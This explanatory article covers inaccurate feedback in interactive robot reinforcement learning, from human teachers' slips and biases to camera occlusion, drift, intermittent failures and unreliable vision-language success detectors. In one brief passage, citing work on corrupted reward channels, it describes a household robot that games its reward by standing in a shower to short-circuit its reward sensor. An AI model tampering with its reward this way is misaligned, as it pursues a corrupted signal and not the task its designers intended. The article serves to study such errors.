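# Wrong feedback in robot reinforcement learning: imperfect teachers, failing sensors and unknown error rates

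## What feedback does a learning robot receive, and when is it wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores. In robotics, this spares engineers from programming every movement by hand, but it usually takes many attempts, and attempts on a physical robot take time and wear it down. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person or a sensor can shorten the process by giving feedback on each action as the robot practises. But people misjudge and sensors drop out, and the robot usually has no advance information about how often, or in which situations, this will happen.

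### The cup task

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) studies this difficulty with a robot arm that learns to pick up a cup. The task is small enough to work through by hand. The arm's gripper moves across a four-by-four grid of squares above a table, and the cup stands below one of the squares.

A state is the situation as the learner records it. Here the state is simply the square that the gripper is over, so there are 16 of them. In every state the robot has five possible actions: it can move one square in any of the four directions, or reach down and attempt a grasp. After each action it receives a reward, which is the number the learner has to maximise over time:

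- +100 for a successful grasp;
- −10 for a failed grasp, or for using up 16 actions without one;
- −1 for any other action.

A robot learning to grasp a cup judges success by how far its gripper closes. It counts the cup as grasped if something stops the fingers before they close fully, since they would close all the way if nothing were between them.

One attempt at the task is an episode, which ends with the first grasp or after 16 actions. The total reward from an episode is its return. Three moves followed by a successful grasp give a return of 97, while closing the gripper on air at the first action gives −10. The robot has 40 episodes to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that brings the highest return.

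Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used a standard method, Q-learning, for this search. The robot keeps a table with one entry, $Q(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in each state $s$. The entry estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After every action the robot corrects the entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

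Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the state the robot has reached. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much the new experience overrides the old estimate. In the cup task, $\gamma$ was 0.9 and $\alpha$ was 1.0. With $\alpha$ at 1.0, each new result completely replaces the old entry, which is reasonable when the same action always has the same effect.

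Suppose all entries start at zero and the robot happens to grasp while it is over the cup. The entry for grasping in that square becomes 100. In a later episode the robot moves onto the cup's square from the one next to it. The move has a reward of −1 but leads to a state whose best entry is 100, so the entry for the move becomes −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89. (With a learning rate of 0.8, it would have risen from zero only to 71.2.) The value of grasping the cup spreads backwards through the table one step of the path at a time, so in a still later episode the entry for a move onto that neighbouring square becomes −1 + 0.9 × 89 = 79.1.

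The robot also has to explore, which means trying actions whose worth it does not yet know. In the cup task it picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where a lower temperature $\tau$ makes it favour actions with high entries more strongly. At the start all five actions are equally likely. The temperature was very low, at 0.1. A failed grasp lowers the entry for grasping in that square to −10 and its weight to $e^{-100}$, so the robot will practically never grasp there again.

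### Why a robot gets a critic as well as a reward

The reward in the cup task is sparse, since only one action in one square earns anything positive. Designers like such rewards because they are easy to write down and hard to get wrong, but robots learn slowly from them. A robot that starts three squares from the cup in a straight line, and chooses at random among five untried actions at each square, has a probability of (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625, of going straight there and grasping. Detours improve the odds, but most first episodes still end with the gripper closing on nothing. Even after the first success, the robot has to travel the same path three more times before its estimate for the first move reflects any of the reward of 100. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with sparse rewards. The learner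 needs a great many samples, and it struggles with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a late reward.

A critic is a second source of information that judges the robot's actions. An onlooker acting as a critic could have told the robot at its first move that it was going the right way. The critic may also be a sensor or another program. It is separate from the learner, unlike the "critic" in actor-critic algorithms, which is a component of the learner. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that researchers can run experiments with trained agents or hand-written rules in place of people, whose accuracy, availability and speed of response all vary at once.

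In the cup task, the critic is a camera with object-recognition software, which estimates where the cup is relative to the gripper. The robot receives positive feedback if the gripper has moved closer to the cup and negative feedback otherwise. This is a good rule on an open grid, since any move that brings the gripper closer lies on a shortest route. If an obstacle were on the table, the robot would sometimes receive positive feedback for moving into a dead end, even with a perfect camera.

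Reward and feedback can disagree without either being wrong. A move towards the cup earns a reward of −1, because every move is penalised, and the feedback "right", because it was the best thing to do. The reward defines the task, while the feedback is evidence about how to perform it. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) therefore treats "right" and "wrong" as labels on the action and does not convert them into extra reward. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues likewise chose learning methods in which feedback influences the choice of action but leaves the reward alone, since changing the reward can change which policy is best.

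Other designers fill the gaps in the reward itself. Several recent systems use vision-language models, which take in both images and text, to score a robot's progress from camera pictures. *DenseReward* (2026) scores every video frame, whereas older systems gave one verdict of success or failure per attempt. *RoboReward* (2026) trained models on 45,000 scored robot episodes and found in simple simulations that robots learned better when the scores were more accurate. Both papers describe the shortage of reliable scoring models as a main obstacle to reinforcement learning on real robots. The cup task belongs to a simpler generation of machines, but how far to trust a camera is still an open question.

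*Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, sorts teaching signals into four main types: demonstrating the task, correcting a particular mistake, evaluating what the robot did, and ranking several attempts against each other. Evaluation is easiest for the teacher, who need not be able to do the task. But it gives the robot little guidance, because judging an action wrong does not show what the right action would have been. Different teachers, or one teacher whose attention wanders, may also judge similar actions differently.

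Feedback evaluates an action after the robot has taken it, whereas advice recommends an action beforehand. If the source is unreliable, a robot that obeys advice carries out a bad suggestion the first time it hears it, while a robot that receives feedback can compare the judgement with the reward before letting it influence the next attempt. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues give this as their reason for working with feedback. Not all papers use the terms this way. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), a survey by Anis Najar and Mohamed Chetouani, uses "advice" as the general term and makes feedback one kind of it, and Griffith and colleagues call labels that arrive after the action "policy advice".

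### Correct feedback and received feedback

To say that feedback is wrong, one needs a standard of correctness. The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states $S$, the actions $A$, the probabilities $T$ that an action in one state leads to another, the reward function $R$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues add two functions to it and call the result an Imperfect Feedback MDP:

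$$(S, A, T, R, F^*, F, \gamma), \qquad F(s,a) = \Gamma(F^*(s,a))$$

The correct feedback, $F^*$, ranks actions as the best policy for the reward $R$ would, so $R$ determines whether feedback is right or wrong. The robot actually receives the feedback $F$. The corruption function $\Gamma$ turns $F^*$ into $F$, and it changes nothing if the critic is flawless.

Taken literally, the formula is too narrow. With only two possible judgements, a fixed $\Gamma$ that depends only on the correct judgement could describe just four critics: one always right, one always wrong, one that approves of everything and one that approves of nothing. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues clearly intend more than this, because their main point is that the correctness of feedback often depends on the state and the action. $\Gamma$ must therefore be able to vary between state-action pairs. The cup task has 16 × 5 = 80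 such pairs, and at each of them $\Gamma$ can keep the correct judgement or flip it. There are therefore 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) possible corruption functions, and the robot has only 40 episodes of experience.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives each state a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the reward the robot observes. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function for the shower maps every true reward to 1, the maximum. In an unaffected state, the function leaves the reward unchanged.

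The simplest summary of a critic is its accuracy, $C$, the probability that a piece of its feedback is correct. The error rate is 1 − $C$. Griffith and colleagues call $C$ consistency. They treat it separately from the likelihood that the critic responds at all, because a mistaken critic supplies false information rather than just withholding it. An automated critic can easily turn missing information into false information. In the cup task, when the arm comes between the camera and the cup, the software may find no cup. It then detects no cup getting closer and sends the robot "wrong" instead of giving no feedback.

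If the gripper was actually approaching the cup, that verdict is a false negative, meaning a good action marked bad. A false positive is a bad action marked good. For example, the gripper might partly cover the cup in the image and lead the software to place the cup too far to the left. The robot would then receive "right" for moving left, away from the real cup. Accuracy alone does not show how many of a critic's errors are of each kind.

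It also does not show where the errors fall. An error is random if, given the correct judgement, its probability does not depend on the state or the action. For example, a loose cable might garble one verdict in ten, wherever the gripper is. Griffith and colleagues base their method on this kind of error. In their model, the teacher knows the right answer, and noise on the way to the robot flips it at one fixed rate. The definition is slightly wider, because it also allows different error rates for good and bad moves. A critic that misses 20% of good moves and passes 5% of bad ones still errs at random if both percentages are the same everywhere on the grid.

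A systematic error recurs in particular states or for particular actions. The hidden cup is an example, because the arm blocks the view whenever the gripper is over certain squares. It blocked the view completely in a quarter of early tests. People make systematic errors too. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues describe a teacher who does not understand how far the arm's joints can bend and approves efficient-looking movements that the arm cannot safely make. This teacher may judge everything else correctly. Repeating a move helps with the loose cable, since most verdicts on the move will be correct, but it makes the hidden cup problem worse, because the robot gets the same false verdict every time and seems to have more and more evidence for it.

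When errors are systematic, the error rate depends on the robot's behaviour as well as on the critic. For example, a camera might lose track of the cup over 4 of the 16 squares, always return "wrong" there, and be correct elsewhere. If the robot wanders evenly over the grid and half its moves lead towards the cup, half the verdicts in those 4 squares are false, so the overall error rate is 12.5%. If the robot improves until every move is a good one, and half its route runs through those squares, every verdict there is false and the same camera has an error rate of 50%.

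### Where an error can enter

So far only the critic has made mistakes. This is a fair simplification for the cup task, because the closing of the gripper is a dependable test of success. A reward that the designers take to be correct is called a trusted reward, and not every robot has one. If a fold of tablecloth stopped the fingers short, the robot would record +100 without having grasped the cup, and Q-learning would spread the mistake backwards through its table of values just as it would a real success. Everitt and colleagues stress that this kind of error is harder to handle than ordinary noise, because most learning methods tolerate a reward that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but not one that is consistently too high in the same place.

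Robots that take their reward from a vision-language model are directly exposed to systematic error, because the model's score is the number they maximise. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) describes two weaknesses of such models. General-purpose models give scores that are not calibrated from one robot state to the next, so small inconsistencies can redirect exploration. Models trained on large collections of robot demonstrations score more accurately, but they misjudge scenes that look different but mean the same. A new tablecloth could be enough to make the score wrong.

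Errors can also arise when the robot misreads its own state. Suppose the gripper is over the second square of a row, but the robot registers the third. The camera correctly returns a positive verdict on a move to the right, and the robot stores that verdict under the third square, where the same move may lead past the cup. The table is then wrong even though the reward and the critic were both correct. Learning under uncertain state readings is a large field with its own mathematics. Here, wrong feedback means an error in the reward or in the critic's judgement. A misread state counts when it causes such an error, for instance when a critic measures the distance to the cup from a mistaken gripper position.

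## How do human teachers give wrong feedback?

Suppose a person replaces the camera in the cup task, watching the gripper and pressing one key for "right" and another for "wrong". Someone who can lean sideways to see past the arm will avoid the camera's worst mistake. But people press the wrong key, react late and stop watching, and they may misunderstand the task or the robot. Sometimes a sensible judgement counts as wrong only because the learner interprets it in a way the teacher did not intend.

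### Slips, delays and lapses of attention

A teacher who knows the right answer can still press the wrong key. Such slips are random errors, like verdicts garbled by a loose cable, if they are equally likely wherever the gripper is. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts compared simulated robots under a stated rule that included a tiebreaker, so they had little room to disagree about the goal. They still got 12.8% of comparisons wrong when they saw the robots in pairs, and 10.8% with an interface for comparing groups. Some of these errors were probably not random, since people are likely to make more mistakes when two robots perform almost equally well.

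A robot can also credit correct feedback to the wrong action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the typical delay between an event and a person's feedback on it at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. They trained a small wheeled robot that chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so feedback could arrive 6 to 24 actions late. Their learning algorithm, COACH, credits feedback to the action a fixed number of steps earlier. This helps, but because the delay varies, a shift set to the middle of the range would still miss by up to nine actions.

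Late feedback can cause random or systematic errors, depending on how the robot is behaving. While it explores at random, a bad move may be followed by a good one or another bad one, so the misplaced feedback follows no consistent pattern. Once the robot settles into a repeated pattern, such as moving the wrong way and then correcting itself, a late "wrong" is applied to the correcting move every time, and the error becomes systematic. A robot that waits for feedback after each move avoids this problem, but it practices more slowly.

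Teachers also comment too early. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) note in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that people use feedback to encourage a learner, or to judge an action they expect it to take next. In earlier research, teachers did this less when they had a separate button for encouragement.

Inattention mostly causes teachers to miss mistakes. Participants in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) supervised an exploring robot while classifying objects as a second task, and found it hard to divide their attention. They tended to step in when the robot stopped, slowed down or went back over ground it had covered. Novice supervisors in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) also relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping. A robot that moves smoothly in the wrong direction may not attract attention the way a stopped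 one does, so the misses cluster on mistakes that are hard to notice instead of occurring at random.

Even attentive supervisors react to a run of events more than to a single action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people experienced in remote control as they supervised simulated robot arms through about 2,000 attempts at three tasks. The supervisors could take over whenever they thought the robot was failing. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but it had made little progress over the preceding steps. A learner that treats each takeover as a sign that the latest action was wrong will therefore often penalise a harmless one. Stalled progress explains the takeovers only in part. A model that used it to predict takeovers in new data caught 61% of them, but only 18% of the takeovers it predicted happened.

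Fatigue is harder to separate from other causes. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which trainers gave less feedback as training went on. The trainers may have been tired, or may have seen less need to comment on a learner that was doing well.

### Misjudging the robot or the goal

The teacher who does not know the arm's joint limits makes systematic errors, all of them false positives near those limits. High overall accuracy can hide these errors. If one move in twenty falls near a limit and the teacher misjudges all of these moves, the accuracy is still 95%.

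People run into these limits when they teach. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks $(ST)^2$* (2025), users demonstrated a long manipulation task to a robot. Some kind of error occurred in 76% of trials when they taught the whole task at once and in 54.5% when they taught it in segments. But they reached the joint limits more often when teaching in segments, perhaps because they ignored how the arm had arrived at its current pose. Someone demonstrating a task at least finds out when the arm will go no further, while an onlooker pressing "right" may never find out.

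A teacher who misunderstands the goal also makes systematic errors. If there were two cups on the table and the teacher had the wrong one in mind, they would give the wrong feedback whenever the robot moved from one cup towards the other, but would still be right about moves that brought it closer to both.

When human preferences contradict the programmed reward, it is not always clear which is wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared the two in two datasets of a simulated hand manipulating a pen and found contradictions in 60% and 55% of cases. The paper treats this as noise, but random choices would contradict the reward only about 50% of the time. The 60% rate suggests that people were consistently looking for something the reward did not measure.

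*Residual Reward Models* (2025) suggests that people may prefer lower-scoring robot behaviour because motion that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. In the study, five volunteers compared short clips of robot behaviour, with each clip's return displayed above it for use as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return. These preferences are errors if the reward defines what is correct, but they may be a better guide than the reward to what people want from a robot.

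A robot can also misread a sensible correction because it has no way to represent what the person meant. In an example from Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, a person pushes a robot arm because it is too close to her. The robot keeps track of the arm's distance from the table, but not of its distance from people. Her push happens to lower the arm, so the robot learns to work closer to the table. The usual learning rule shows why:

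$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\left[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right]$$

Here $\xi_R$ is the path the robot had planned and $\xi_H$ is the path after the push. $\Phi$ adds up the features the robot knows about along a path, $\hat\theta$ holds the cost it assigns to each one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Since only known features appear in the rule, the robot treats any push that alters one of them as feedback about that feature. Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot check how efficient the push was. Someone who wanted the arm lower would push it straight down, so a mostly sideways push was probably meant to change something else, and the robot learns less from it.

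### The same action, judged differently

All these cases assume that each action has one correct label, which the teacher either gives or fails to give. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge actions this way. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares.

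Participants first saw three standards of behaviour. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told each participant that their dog had already been trained to one of these standards. After each step, the participant rated it on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise), with zero meaning "do nothing".

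The feedback had no effect on the dog, because the researchers had programmed its behaviour in advance. In the first two episodes, that behaviour was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, so everyone saw the same first action in the same state, and only the dog's earlier behaviour differed.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the step | Median |
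|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The group with the "bad" dog differed significantly from each of the others, and no other differences between groups were significant. Ratings varied widely within every group, with standard deviations of more than 20 points.

Praise for improvement doesn't fit the definition of correct feedback, $F^*(s,a)$, which depends only on the state and the action. The detour is not the best route, so its first step should always receive "wrong", and the people who praised a formerly bad dog for taking it made an error. But they were rewarding an improvement, and would presumably have stopped once the dog had mastered the detour. No single accuracy $C$ could describe such teachers throughout training. Methods such as Policy Shaping, which count positive and negative verdicts, would add their earlier and later judgements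 together. If a dog received 20 approvals for the detour while it was improving and 10 disapprovals afterwards, the count would still favour the detour.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this is good teaching, because it always gives the learner a direction in which to improve. They propose that people compare an action with what the learner usually does, and model this with the advantage function:

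$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, with later rewards discounted. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected reward from following $\pi$ from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +5 when the learner almost always chooses the worst action, but about −5 once it almost always chooses the best. The best action's advantage shrinks toward zero, which would explain why trainers stop praising a skill the learner has acquired. COACH treats feedback as an advantage, and converges to a policy that is at least locally optimal if teachers do give feedback of this form.

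The dog experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, but weaker evidence for this particular formula. A dog that has always taken the detour and takes it again is doing as well as usual, so the step has zero advantage and the formula predicts neutral feedback. Yet the participants who saw this dog gave the most negative feedback on average, perhaps because they were punishing it for failing to improve.

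### Competent robots and their supervisors

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a related effect with a real robot arm. Sixty people each watched the arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. If they thought an attempt would fail, they could take hold of the arm and guide it. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and promised a bonus for successful attempts, but the arm was following preset paths.

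The arm was heading for success in 25% of attempts for half the participants and in 75% for the other half. Each half was split into three groups of ten, and each group saw a different style of motion. "Predictable" motion was short and efficient. "Legible" motion exaggerated the arm's direction so that an onlooker could tell early where it was going, and "illegible" motion started towards the wrong holes.

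| | Less competent robot | More competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failing attempts that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successful attempts that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers had predicted the opposite in both rows, expecting people to trust a competent robot too much. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. When the motion was legible, participants stepped in after 13.6 seconds on average with the competent robot and 14.8 seconds with the poor one. The style of motion did not significantly affect how accurately they judged whether a correction was necessary.

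If a correction means "wrong" and leaving the robot alone means "right", a missed correction is a false positive and an unnecessary one is a false negative. After accounting for how many attempts were heading for failure, the overall error rate was about 9% with the poor robot and 8% with the competent one. But more than 90% of the errors with the poor robot were false positives, while more than 90% with the competent robot were false negatives. A supervisor might therefore shift from missing corrections to making unnecessary ones as a robot improves. The experiment did not test this directly, because each participant saw only one level of competence.

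The rate of unnecessary corrections also varied greatly between people, with a mean of 9.8% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Participants missed more corrections in the first half of these one-hour sessions than in the second, so tiredness does not seem to have been the main problem.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed recordings of 120 participants from this research. Many corrections came very late in the arm's movement, and only 6.5% of the data were early corrections. A learner that interprets no correction as approval would therefore treat most of a failing movement as good.

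### What silence means

A teacher who says nothing may be satisfied, mildly dissatisfied or out of the room. Cederborg and colleagues studied silence by having 26 volunteers watch videos of Pac-Man, a game in which a character eats pellets in a maze while avoiding a ghost. The volunteers pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". The game paused after each move, so they had time to respond, but on average they were silent 30% of the time.

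For the first videos that counted, the researchers did not tell the volunteers what silence would mean. They then told half the volunteers that the learner would take silence to mean a good action, and the other half that it would take silence to mean a bad one. Everyone judged the same games again, mirrored so that they would not recognise them. A Q-learning program then played 1,000 games with each set of verdicts, using Policy Shaping and assuming that 70% of the verdicts were correct. The researchers also tested a simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy.

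| Source of feedback | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no guidance on silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Volunteers judging Pac-Man's actions gave less useful feedback when they were told that silence meant "good". They were told to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and "correct" only if they were sure the action was the best one. They may have stopped praising actions that were good enough.

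The researchers also varied how the program interpreted silence. It learned faster when it counted silence as approval, even with feedback from people who had been told that silence would mean "bad". This advantage may come partly from the quality of the play in the videos, so it doesn't show that people are silent when they are content. The actions were better than random ones, and a program that received "good" for all of them did better than one that received "bad" for all of them. With a learner that mostly fails, the same rule could count many mistakes as approved.

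People were also more useful than the simulated teacher, which marked actions as bad if they departed from its own strategy, even when those actions were part of another way to win. Human teachers could accept several strategies. If the researchers had judged the volunteers' feedback against the simulated teacher's, they would have counted some of the volunteers' best judgements as errors.

Outside the laboratory, a robot often receives no feedback because nobody is there. Short, Allevato and Thomaz (2019), in *SAIL*, placed a robot in the atrium of a public building, where it asked passers-by to mark its actions as successes or failures. They labelled 163 of its 496 actions, or about one label every two minutes. Some or all of the people in a group often left after the robot failed, so actions that followed a failure were less likely to be labelled. These gaps do little harm if the robot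 learns nothing from unlabelled actions, but a robot that counts silence as approval will treat whatever it does after people leave as correct.

### How often people are wrong

Measured error rates vary with what people have to judge. The supervisors in the shape-sorting experiment were wrong in 8 or 9% of attempts, but they only had to decide whether the arm would reach the right hole. Choosing the best movement at each moment is harder. Teegavarapu and colleagues used a reference program, trained on the same tasks, to compare each human correction with the action the robot would have taken. The human action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. Some of these apparent errors may be different but workable approaches, such as grasping an object from the other side.

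Judging actions may also be harder than suggesting them. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people who suggested actions to a learner were more accurate, gave more advice per episode and were willing to help for longer than people who evaluated its actions.

Such measurements are scarce, partly because researchers often test their methods on simulated teachers. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review, covering 2012 to 2024, of methods that learn from human preferences. In that review, fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors.

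The choice of simulated supervisor can change which learning method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by their success with four human supervisors, then repeated the comparison with simulated ones. A simulated supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking as the humans. One that reacted to individual bad actions, as earlier work commonly assumed supervisors do, produced a different ranking.

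## How do failing sensors give wrong feedback?

Unlike a human teacher, a sensor applies a fixed standard. The camera in the cup task uses the same rule for every move, whether the robot is exploring at random or has nearly mastered the task. Its mistakes come from bad readings and from how the software processes them before the robot receives feedback.

### From image to feedback

A verdict on a move takes four steps:

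1. The camera takes a picture of the table.
2. Object-recognition software looks for the cup and estimates its position.
3. The program works out the distance between the gripper and the cup.
4. If the distance is smaller than it was before the move, the robot receives "right". Otherwise it receives "wrong".

The "otherwise" in the last step covers two cases. The gripper may have moved away from the cup, or the arm may have hidden the cup, leaving the software with no new distance to compare. The program gives no warning in the second case, and the robot cannot tell this "wrong" from one given because the gripper moved away.

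Programmers can easily make this mistake without noticing. Many programs mark a missing number with a special value called "not a number". In standard computer arithmetic, any test of whether this value is smaller than another is false, so a simple if-else rule will return "wrong".

One missing reading can also spoil two verdicts, because the program uses each distance both as the result of one move and as the starting point for the next. Both comparisons fail unless the program remembers where it last found the cup.

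The remedy is to add a third output, "no feedback", for missing readings. The robot then learns from the reward alone in those places, which is slower, but it receives no false information. This only works if the software can detect that a reading is missing, and some faults produce a believable number instead.

### What each fault does to the feedback

| Fault | What the software has to work with | Feedback the robot receives |
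|---|---|---|
| Dropout | No reading, for example because of a loose cable | "Wrong" for every move, if the program treats missing readings as failures |
| Stuck value | The same distance every time | "Wrong" for every move, since the distance never shrinks |
| Drift | A cup position that slowly departs from the true one | Correct at first, later false for some moves near the cup |
| Occlusion | No cup or only part of one, because something blocks the view | "Wrong" where the cup is hidden, and errors of either kind where it is partly visible |
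| False detection | The position of another object, such as a bowl | "Right" for moves towards the bowl, even if they lead away from the cup |

The effect of a stuck value depends on which value sticks. If the software keeps reporting an old position for the cup but still tracks the gripper, its feedback stays correct until somebody moves the cup.

Drift can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose the cup stands in the third column of the grid, and the camera slowly tilts so that the software places the cup further and further to the left. The feedback depends only on whether a move brings the robot closer to the cup's estimated position, so it stays the same until the error exceeds half a square. Just past that point, the estimate is nearer to the second column than to the third, so a move from the second column to the third receives "wrong" and the reverse move receives "right". This affects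 only 8 of the 48 possible moves between neighbouring squares, but a robot that follows the feedback will end up one column too far to the left and miss the cup.

Occlusion was a large problem in the cup task. When Kessler Faulkner and colleagues first tested their setup, the gripper fully hid the cup in 25% of states (4 of the 16 squares) and partly hid it in another 12.5% (2 squares). These percentages are shares of squares rather than error rates, which also depend on the robot's moves. Changes in the indoor lighting, movement and the position of the arm also added noise.

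*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) also lists temperature and lighting as causes of noisy sensor readings. For a signal with two values, it defines $e_+$ as the probability that a good result appears as bad, and $e_-$ as the probability that a bad result appears as good. If a camera loses 10% of its readings at random and the program records each lost reading as a bad result, $e_+$ is 0.1 and $e_-$ is 0, so all the errors are false negatives. The main version of the model uses the same two rates in every state, so it suits a loose cable, which can fail in any state, better than a hidden cup, which causes errors only in some states.

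### Failures that come and go

A loose cable seldom fails for just one reading. It is more likely to lose contact for several steps and then recover. A simple model of this has two states, working and failed. Suppose that a working camera fails with probability 0.02 at each step, and a failed one recovers with probability 0.18. In the long run, failures and recoveries must balance, which gives the share of time $d$ that the camera is down:

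$$0.18\,d = 0.02\,(1-d), \qquad d = \frac{0.02}{0.02+0.18} = 0.10$$

The camera is down 10% of the time. Failures last an average of 1/0.18, or about 5.6 steps, and working periods last an average of 1/0.02, or 50 steps.

A camera that failed independently at each step, with a probability of 0.1, would lose just as many readings. But the losses would fall very differently:

| | Failures that last | Independent failures |
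|---|---|---|
| Readings lost | 10% | 10% |
| 16-step episodes with no failure | 66% | 19% |
| Average losses in an episode that has any | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Chance of losing three given readings in a row | 6.7% | 0.1% |

An engineer who checks the camera for one full episode has about a 66% chance of finding nothing wrong. The camera has to be working at the first step and then not fail at any of the next 15, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.98¹⁵.

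The last row matters most for the robot. If it takes three moves to reach the cup, a failure will cover all three on about one trip in 15. The robot then receives "wrong" for every move even when all three were right, and it gets no correct feedback that would give it reason to doubt the rest. If failures were independent, this would happen on one trip in a thousand.

Lasting failures also make the failure rate harder to measure. The correlation between the camera's condition at one step and the next is 1 − 0.02 − 0.18 = 0.8, so each new reading mostly repeats what the previous one already showed. A standard approximation gives the number of independent readings that would be equally informative:

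$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-0.8}{1+0.8} = \frac{n}{9}$$

Ninety readings from this camera give about as much information about its failure rate as ten independent readings. If the true failure rate is 10%, the standard error of the estimate is about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 points for 90 independent readings. After 90 steps, it would be hard to tell this camera from one that hardly ever fails or one that fails twice as often.

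Errors from a loose cable are still random, so repeating a move still helps if the repeats are far enough apart. Occlusion can look similar in a record of when readings went missing, because the cup disappears for several steps as the gripper crosses the blocked squares. Recording the gripper's position at each gap would help to distinguish the two, since gaps from a loose cable aren't tied to particular squares.

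### Success detectors that learn from examples

A rule for moving closer to a cup is easy to write, but folding a towel would need a different one. A learned success detector avoids hand-written rules by using images or video of an attempt, usually with a written instruction, to estimate whether the robot carried out the task. It often gives a single label to the whole attempt, so one error can mislabel dozens of actions.

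In the simplest cases, the feedback comes from object-detection software. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), robots searched for an object that was out of view at the start, and received a high reward when the software detected it clearly. A high reward very early in an episode was therefore probably a false detection. These early rewards appeared in 2.7% of episodes for one bookshelf task and 68.8% for another. The robots' searches succeeded 92% of the time on the first task and 81% on the second, but they completed each task 44% of the time. The paper concludes that cleaner rewards go with better performance. The evidence for this is weak because the tasks also differed in difficulty, and the task with the lowest completion rate, 20%, had early high rewards in only 12.8% of its episodes.

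Newer detectors are mostly vision-language models. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one model's judgments with human labels on 40 attempts. When the model output yes or no directly, it labeled 8 of the 18 failures as successes (a 44% false positive rate) and 7 of the 22 successes as failures (a 32% false negative rate).

Guo and colleagues then counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced the false positives. A stricter cut-off can increase the number of missed successes, but these were the less harmful error. The researchers used the detector to select simulated attempts for the robot to imitate, so a missed success only wasted an example, while a false positive would have taught the robot to copy a failure. After two rounds, the robot's average success rate on five real tasks was 87%, compared with 75% when it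 imitated only successful real attempts. This suggests that an unreliable detector can still be useful if most of its errors are the less harmful kind.

Forty attempts are a small sample, and detectors perform very differently from one dataset to another. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector labels correctly. Guessing scores 50%. The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%, and none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact between parts. Detectors did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on whether two things were touching, such as a gripper and a cup.

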